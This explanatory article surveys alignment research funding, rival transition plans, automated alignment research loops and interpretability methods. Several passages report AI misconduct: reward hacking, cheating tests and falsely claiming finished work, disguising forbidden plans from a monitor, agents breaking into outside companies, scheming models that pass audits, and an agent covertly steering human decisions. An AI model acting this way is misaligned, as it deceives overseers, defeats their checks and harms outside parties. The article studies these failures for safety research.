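# Alignment research funding in rival plans for the transition to superintelligence

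## Alignment research, its budget and the plans compared

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes securing AI systems, measuring their dangerous abilities and, as most people use the term, policy. Much of the interest in alignment research comes from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies, governments and campaigners disagree about whether to build such systems quickly, slowly or not at all, but nearly all of them call for more alignment research.

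Suppose a shop trains a customer service chatbot by rewarding it for the star ratings customers leave after each chat. The shop wants its customers helped, but ratings don't reliably measure help. Customers tend to leave five stars when told a refund is coming, even if there is no refund, so the training strengthens a habit of promising refunds. The shop can fix this easily, because angry customers write in within a fortnight and it can retrain the chatbot. The developers of a much more capable system might not notice such a problem in time, or might no longer be able to correct it. Researchers worry especially about scheming, in which an AI system hides aims that differ from those its developers intended, because a scheming system would behave well in the tests meant to expose it.

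Researchers work on this problem in several ways. Some develop training methods to instil the wanted behaviour. In the best-known method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings, so that an examiner need not rely on behaviour alone. Others study how people can oversee systems that outperform them, for instance by having a second AI system look for faults in the first one's answer. Theorists look for mathematical accounts of goals and learning that would hold even for systems nobody has built yet. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace much of the technical agenda to one paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its list of five problems included "reward hacking", which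 is what the chatbot was doing, and the oversight of systems too capable for people to check directly.

Roytburg and Miller also report that researchers in AI ethics, who study bias and other present harms, use "alignment" to mean a question about whose values a system serves, while safety researchers use it to mean a question of control. In Roytburg and Miller's author network, 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. The plans and most of the budgets below use the word in the safety researchers' sense.

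### The plans, and three jobs for research

A transition plan is a published proposal for how a company, a state or the world should get from today's AI to superintelligence, or avoid building it. The main plans have very different goals.

- OpenAI, in a plan that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced in July 2023, wants automated alignment research: AI systems that do most of the work of aligning their successors.
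- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that he wants interpretability to be good enough by 2027 to detect most problems in a model reliably.
- Google DeepMind's safety researchers, in a long paper of April 2025, want alignment training backed by monitoring and access controls that would limit the harm even from a misaligned model.
- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a managed slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarizes its 2026 proposal as minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on the model that developers may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.
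- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It wants a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI that would last years or decades.

Some large funding programmes are worth comparing with these plans, although they are not plans for the transition. They include Britain's Alignment Project and the $160 million grant that created the research organization Resolution.

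The plans differ in how much they depend on alignment research producing something usable by the time very capable systems are ready. Some would fail without it, because development goes on at close to full speed and their backers expect the research to succeed in time. OpenAI's 2023 proposal and Amodei's 2025 proposal lean this way. Others, such as Google DeepMind's, would have worse odds but still have other safeguards. Under MIRI's plan, the halt on development would continue, and MIRI's draft treaty rests on the view that research cannot succeed unless development stops.

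The AI Futures Project falls between the last two positions, since it thinks research can succeed but wants to give it more time. Amodei has moved in that direction. By 2026, Gan reports, he was arguing that developers should slow down and spend the time gained on safety research. Because an author's views can diverge from the reasoning in their plan, it is safer to classify proposals than people.

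Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out the hedging view in a model where an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and customers. A regulator tries to keep the cumulative risk of catastrophe down while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Also cutting capability research, within the permitted delay, lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point under the rules he tested. These reductions are large, but few people would accept the remaining risk in any other industry. The results also depend on Gan's assumption that safety research accumulates knowledge that lowers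 the hazard. Someone who shares MIRI's view would reject that assumption for research done under racing conditions, and the model cannot settle the disagreement because it takes the assumption as given.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety newsletter *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* described a debate among people worried about AI over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities or to ensure that the most responsible developers stay ahead.

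### How much money

No official body keeps accounts for alignment research, so the best figures come from the funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It published its own totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders, though its compiler warns that many entries are best guesses. The sums in the table below come from adding the bulletin's rows.

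The other side of the comparison is capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its own commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $351 million | Over $1 billion (projected) |
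| *AI safety funder bulletin* | Eleven funders of AI safety, added up | About $0.55 billion | About $1.8 billion (projected) |
| Fitzgerald | Capital spending of four firms | | $720–740 billion (company guidance) |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Capital spending of five firms | | Up to $828 billion (company guidance) |

On these numbers, the four largest spenders will lay out about $400 for every dollar the listed funders expect to give. Between January and October 2026, the four firms raised their combined guidance by about $80 billion or more, which is over forty times the year's projected safety philanthropy.

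The comparison is rough on both sides. Capital spending covers buildings, chips and power. Most of it is for AI, according to New York Times reporting relayed in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, but data centres serve paying customers as well as research. The philanthropic total leaves out what the AI companies themselves spend on safety. A fairer comparison would set safety against capability work inside the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of that kind from staffing and thought the safety side looked like a rounding error. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but only an enormous correction would bring the two sums close together.

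### Why the estimates differ

Sources disagree on even the best-documented figure in the field, Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts them at $400 million, while the funder itself reports $351 million. The bulletin's compiler added up public grants from two of the funder's funds, whereas Coefficient Giving counted three categories of work, which probably explains the gap. Both figures cover more than alignment research. Coefficient Giving cites two grantees as examples of its larger ambitions: Redwood Research, which does technical safety research, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. An estimate of spending on aligning AI systems would include the money for Redwood but exclude most of the money for Epoch.

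Coefficient Giving reports commitments, some of which run for several years, such as more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and $68 million for Epoch over three. Money committed in 2026 will therefore pay salaries in 2027 and 2028. Other 2026 entries in the bulletin are extrapolations. The compiler reached about $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, by doubling the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate from grants announced so far. Some money may also be counted twice, as when one funder gives through another.

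These projections depend on how well the AI companies do. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed safety funding would be if the leading AI companies lost most of their value, and he suspects that even funders outside those companies hold much of their wealth in AI. If he is right, a crash would shrink both the safety budget and the AI investment it is supposed to keep up with.

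The largest gap in the funding data is company spending, for which *AI safety funder bulletin* has no row. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 survey, estimated it by multiplying the estimated size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. This gave about $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The same method would give a higher figure today, but it captures pay far better than computing power, which experiments on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) need in large amounts. This weakness has become worse with time.

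The totals also omit public money, such as the funding for Britain's Alignment Project. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported the project at its launch as a £15 million fund, and Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes it as an international coalition with Canadian funding. The totals are overwhelmingly Western. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, largely because of Chinese rules on philanthropy rather than a lack of interested people.

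Some companies describe their whole business as safety. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after he left OpenAI, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Its stated goal is to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Counting that money as safety funding would more than quadruple the 2026 total, while excluding it means judging that the company is mainly building superintelligence, however carefully.

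Critics of the field have an incentive to define it broadly. Fortune (2025) described Nirit Weiss-Blatt as a scholar of tech culture who maps the organizations that warn of AI catastrophe, and reported her earlier figure of more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt published a new map with a total of about $2.9 billion. That total includes projected money as well as money already given, so it isn't comparable to a yearly budget. It is best read as a critic's tally of a movement's resources.

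The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, gives a still larger figure, with $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion more pledged. It puts the donors' gifts to political candidates, undisclosed-donor groups and AI safety organizations at $611 million, roughly a tenth of the amount it says was spent. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's account of these figures and calls that account deceptive.

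### How many people

In the most careful headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022, and that policy, advocacy and other non-technical work had another 500. For each organization, he checked team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. The technical workforce in his data grew by about 21 percent a year, much more slowly than funding. At that rate, it would reach about 730 in 2026.

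McAleese's readers thought he had missed people, mainly inside the companies. He estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that each revision had raised the counts for past years, and calculated that the true current number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than McAleese's, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese agreed that he could be underestimating the companies, where many employees work on safety only some of the time. His technical list also includes computer-security firms and forecasters, so it overcounts people doing alignment research in the strict sense. Olson's impression from early 2026, that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, suggests a few hundred and is the loosest of these estimates.

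Counting authors gives a very different estimate of the field's size. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had published safety papers, and no ethics papers, at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 1,233 of them had published two or more safety papers. Most of the rest are presumably students and researchers who worked on the subject briefly. Whether to include them depends on whether the count is meant to cover everyone who has ever contributed or only those who would be working on the problem next year. For the latter, about a thousand full-time technical researchers in 2025 is a reasonable upper guess.

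More money is coming to a field that is still small, and donors can choose where to send it. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, late November 2026) observes that people who want to reduce the risk can fund alignment or efforts to slow AI down, and that substantial sums now go to both. The transition plans mostly avoid that choice by endorsing alignment research whatever else they propose. OpenAI, the AI Futures Project and MIRI could all welcome the same grant to the same team of researchers, though they may not expect the same thing from it.

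## OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do the research

In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's new Superalignment team, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share.

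Leike and Sutskever thought that training on human preferences would stop working once models became much smarter than the people judging them, and they did not expect human researchers to find the whole solution. Their team therefore planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align later systems. Leike admitted that aligning a superintelligence directly looked very hard, but he thought researchers only ever had to align the next model in the series, which he considered much easier.

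The automated researcher would itself need to be aligned, so most of the technical plan was about aligning the first one. Other AI systems would help people evaluate work that was too difficult to judge unaided, and the team would use those evaluations in training. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. This test is limited because a method that catches the kinds of misalignment researchers know how to create may miss kinds that arise by accident.

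OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, Leike and Sutskever hoped its findings would help OpenAI and everyone else "plan appropriately". They did not commit to stopping the development of more capable models.

### A national lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a contributor to the Superalignment announcement, made the same idea part of a national strategy in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024. In this strategy, automated alignment research takes place during a race between countries, and the leading country is supposed to use part of its lead to work on safety.

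The time available for research then depends on how close the rival is. Suppose a country believes it is a year ahead and its researchers need six months to make the next model safe. It can wait for them and still be ahead. If its real lead is four months, waiting means falling behind, and its leaders will be tempted to skip the safety checks.

Leaders may not know which of these situations they are in. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. They worry that two countries could go to war because each thinks it would win, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to know how much of a lead a country can safely give up. They also mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

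Rendall and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner among the writers who argue that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. The more firmly a government believes this, the less willing it will be to give up months of its lead. Rendall and colleagues conclude that racing would lead developers to cut corners on safety. They add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint might provoke it to start.

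### The loop and its conditions

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute sketch how a programme of this kind might use one model to help align the next in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They draw on earlier proposals, including one by Leike. They number the models, and Agent 0 starts the process.

1. The company's staff satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming.
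2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1, its more capable successor.
3. They combine the evidence into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. It could take the form of a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work, including on the research for Agent 2.
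5. The cycle repeats, with people doing a smaller share of the work each time.

In the early rounds, agents write code, run experiments and look for flaws, while people choose the questions and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents propose research directions and draft the safety assessments. People then read the agents' reports, roughly as a funding body reads reports from the researchers it pays.

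Agent 0 has to be capable enough to help align Agent 1, so the gap between them must stay small. Smaller gaps mean more rounds, and each round is another chance to get the assessment wrong. If each assessment independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting ten right in a row would be about 60 percent. The 95 percent is only an illustration, and the errors would probably not be independent, because a scheming Agent 3 could sabotage the research on Agent 4. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, call this a misalignment cycle in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They worry that each misaligned generation would be more capable than the one before.

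Agent 1 is about to do research on Agent 2, so the company needs to know whether Agent 1 is scheming and whether anyone will be able to judge its research. Even a model with no hidden aims could produce work that nobody can check.

The first step has the least support, because there is no earlier trusted model to help examine Agent 0. People have to rely on existing tests, which have failed recently. Anthropic's models attacked outside companies during cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic concluded afterwards that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which standard alignment tests could not distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. These cases make it hard to take a clean test result as proof that Agent 0 isn't scheming, though they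 don't establish that any current model is.

In response to this uncertainty, the AI Futures Project would hand research over to AI systems only after a slowdown, and MIRI rejects the approach altogether.

### Errors that look like good work

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if Agent 0 isn't scheming, the loop could still go wrong without anyone noticing. If the researchers can't find a way to align Agent 1, they will know it, and the company can hold the model back. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the researchers might wrongly believe they have succeeded.

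They borrow Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Checking a mathematical proof is crisp because experts reliably agree on whether it works, while deciding what an experiment implies is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. It's hard to define a bus precisely, for example, but people can reliably say whether there is one in a photograph. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when people make systematic mistakes on them. An agent trained on their feedback will learn to make the same mistakes, and they will approve its work.

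Alignment research involves many tasks like this because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Instead, they test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial conversation or the behaviour of a weaker model, and then judge how far the result applies to the model they are worried about. Researchers trying to make models more capable usually have an easier task, because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again.

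The evidence is also hard to add up. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if Agent 1 is not scheming as if it is. If the odds start even and the results are independent, the combined odds are 1,024 to 1 against scheming, or less than a 0.1 percent chance. Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the results are not evidence either way if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5 percent, some fifty times higher, even if every paper reported its findings correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect real bodies of research to have many such connections, some of which nobody will have spotted.

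Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think an AI agent's mistakes would be harder to catch. Training rewards the agent for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The agent will also make some strange errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and they can produce research faster than people can read it carefully. Eventually their arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot understand.

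Some evidence suggests that models misreport their work. According to figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These figures include only cases that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often errors in AI-written alignment research get past reviewers, so the size of the problem is still a matter of argument. They propose an experiment that would help measure it, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

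With cheap AI labour, agents could repeat every experiment many times. This would expose careless work and lucky results, but it would do much less to correct a mistaken belief, shared by everyone involved, about what the experiment measures. Other sciences have corrected such beliefs over decades. Physicists in the nineteenth century, for example, thought light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until later experiments and theory persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers may not have decades, because a company could deploy a misaligned model before anyone discovers the mistake.

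The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Bowkis and colleagues based some of their description of the loop on the essay. They also cite it for one possible solution: understanding how training generalizes well enough to predict when an agent that does well on checkable tasks will also do well on uncheckable ones. For instance, researchers could train an agent to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, then rely on it to design better ones. To do this safely, they would need good reason to think that skill at predicting test outcomes carries over to designing tests.

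Another approach breaks a difficult judgment into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Two AI systems might debate a claim until their disagreement narrows to a single point, which a person then decides. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this kind can handle a full safety assessment. Some of the smaller judgments would still be hard, and the methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on one another.

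Both approaches are unsolved problems in alignment research, so a plan that relies on agents to do that research is partly circular. But many experiments on generalization have clear outcomes, and agents could start on those while people still make the difficult judgments. How much this helps depends on how much of the field turns out to be checkable.

### Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers

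Anthropic has tried automating alignment research on problems where progress is easy to measure. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the company's first trial, in which Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

A broader experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on each of ten alignment failures separately, including deception, power seeking, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

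For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results. Before any method ran, a separate copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used test data.

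A method's score on a benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 40 to 70 percent scored 0.5, because it closed 30 of the 60 remaining points. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. This kept agents from concentrating on the easiest benchmark. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

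The comparison with people was less even. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method won on all seven. However:

- The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly.
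- The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.
- On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check for lost capabilities, so the agents had little to beat.

Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

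In its own summary of the work, Anthropic reports a much larger margin on deception, saying that its automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent. The 20 percent is an average over proposals from six people, while the 85 percent comes from the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs. Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

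The check for lost capabilities was also fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. Those methods still passed because the tests were so small that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would reliably count against a method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

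Another part of the study comes closer to the real loop. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 percent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

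Chen and colleagues also found suspected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. A few agents tried to disguise forbidden plans from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, and it warns that future models might not.

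The experiment is good evidence that agents can already do useful alignment work when a benchmark measures their success. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about problems without them. But none of the ten failures was scheming, which the loop most needs to rule out, and no agent had to write a safety assessment.

### OpenAI's new deadline

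OpenAI now has a later date and a broader goal. In October 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, forecast AI systems that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target by its own measurements.

OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such systems still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

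OpenAI also reported that, by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 by November. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI now plans to have a fully automated researcher eight months after the date by which Leike and Sutskever hoped to have solved alignment with the help of one. The planned system's purpose has also widened from alignment research in 2023 to advancing both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI points out that the system can work on safety, but it can also speed up development of the models that need aligning. The benefit to safety therefore depends on how the company divides the system's time, and OpenAI's September post gives no figure for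 that.

In that post, OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It also says it cannot assume that safety research will keep pace with capabilities. It now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but it does not say in the post what an automated researcher would have to demonstrate before taking over alignment work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

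OpenAI has also become more specific about what it would do if the research fell behind. It says it will slow or stop work on systems that it can't adequately safeguard, and it has already done so to some extent. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that reduction. Restricting a dangerous model may still be worthwhile, but it gives safety researchers less extra time if the company uses the freed computing power for other development work.

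### How much work companies have handed over

The loop ends in handoff, the point at which people let AI systems take over safety research and decisions about further AI development. Pistillo and colleagues prefer to treat handoff as a gradual process and to track separately how far AI systems have taken over doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

Companies have already handed much of the work to AI systems. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. AI systems are also taking over review. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people examine about 50 of those. This could be adequate if the monitors and the reviewers are both good at finding serious problems. Apollo has helped test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures for them to find, but Pistillo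 and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

Decision-making has shifted to AI systems the least. People still set the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential steps, such as deploying a new model. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies are increasingly handing even safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI, and they cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Their claim goes further than the estimate supports, because Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise it and approve the results.

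Pistillo and colleagues also say that companies expect to complete handoff in 2027 or 2028, with no people left in the process. Their two sources are a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and OpenAI's September post, in which the company describes an automated researcher working under human supervision. OpenAI's published target is therefore compatible with complete handoff but does not commit the company to it.

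It is harder to find out which decisions companies intend to keep for people. Anthropic has said it is considering a requirement for people to review and approve certain decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues report that it has not yet said which ones. Formal approval may also be a weak safeguard. In a trial by Anthropic researchers, people made research decisions with help from an AI agent that had secretly been told to favour one option, and they chose that option 86 percent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure does not measure the agent's influence. Agent 0 could similarly influence someone deciding whether to approve Agent 1, since it would have supplied much of the evidence and perhaps drafted the recommendation.

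## Anthropic's aim of reliable interpretability by 2027

Someone could judge much better whether to approve Agent 1 if they could look inside it and see what it was aiming at. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set Anthropic the similar goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a model's workings emerge from training, and nobody can tell from its billions of numbers why it produced one word rather than another. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked.

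The 2027 goal was more modest than Amodei's ultimate aim, an "MRI for AI" that would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He said he would "bet strongly" on having that within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By his estimates, AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive several years before such a scan.

To help narrow the gap, Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it if they didn't. He also invited academics, especially neuroscientists, to work on it, because much of the research doesn't need huge computing power. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He opposed mandating the scans themselves because the methods were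 too immature for anyone to say what a law should require.

Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. If these controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to improve interpretability. But if the most powerful systems were due in 2027 and the United States waited a full two years, the systems would arrive in 2029, still before the period in which Amodei was confident of having an MRI-like scanner for AI models. He thought a partial scanner would still catch some problems. But even in 2025, his timetable worked only if research sped up, AI progress slowed down, or a partial scanner turned out to be enough.

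### Three scenarios for alignment

Two years earlier, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic had explained why it wanted to look inside models. It declined to guess how hard alignment would be and described three scenarios, each with a different role for research.

- If alignment is easy, existing training methods are already close to sufficient. Research helps useful AI arrive sooner and reduces lesser harms, while misuse and economic upheaval become the main worries.
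- If alignment is moderately hard, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Research has to find safe ways of training powerful systems and get other developers to adopt them.
- If alignment is practically impossible, research has to produce evidence of this that is strong enough to persuade the world not to build very advanced AI.

Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference in the middle scenario. At the easier end, the company thought it could make progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. At the harder end, interpretability seemed like its most promising approach. It also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world would halt AI progress while researchers kept working.

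The best and worst scenarios can look the same. If training goes well, Anthropic expects to produce models that pass even very hard behavioural tests. But if a scheming model would pass as often as an aligned one, passing is no evidence that a model is aligned. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart was nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called the research a "big, risky bet".

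The company also said that it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Interpretability was supposed to provide some of that evidence, so if the research failed, Anthropic would remain unsure which scenario it was in.

### Finding features

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. Each position in a list is called a neuron. Models would be simplest to interpret if each neuron stood for one idea, but most neurons in language models responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers did find some single-idea neurons in image models, including one that responded to cars, partly by detecting wheels underneath.

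The explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. For example, a tiny network with two neurons could represent cats as (1, 0), boats as (−0.5, 0.87) and Tuesdays as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron then goes up for cats and down for boats and Tuesdays, which makes no sense on its own. But anyone who knows the three directions can read the network, provided the concepts rarely occur together, because if all three were equally present, the numbers would cancel to zero.

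Researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they train a second, simpler network to find them. This network, a sparse autoencoder, learns a long dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. In a standard version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i$ (never negative) is how strongly that direction is present. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalizes using many directions at once. Raising $\lambda$ gives a description that uses fewer directions but leaves more out. An auditor who reads only the dictionary entries will miss whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

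Researchers call the resulting directions features. Another AI system usually labels each feature by looking at the text on which it is active, because there are far too many for people to label. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of those in Claude 3 Sonnet.

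A label could be wrong, so researchers also test features by changing them. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a label alone because it shows that the feature affects the model's behavior.

### Tracing steps and auditing a model

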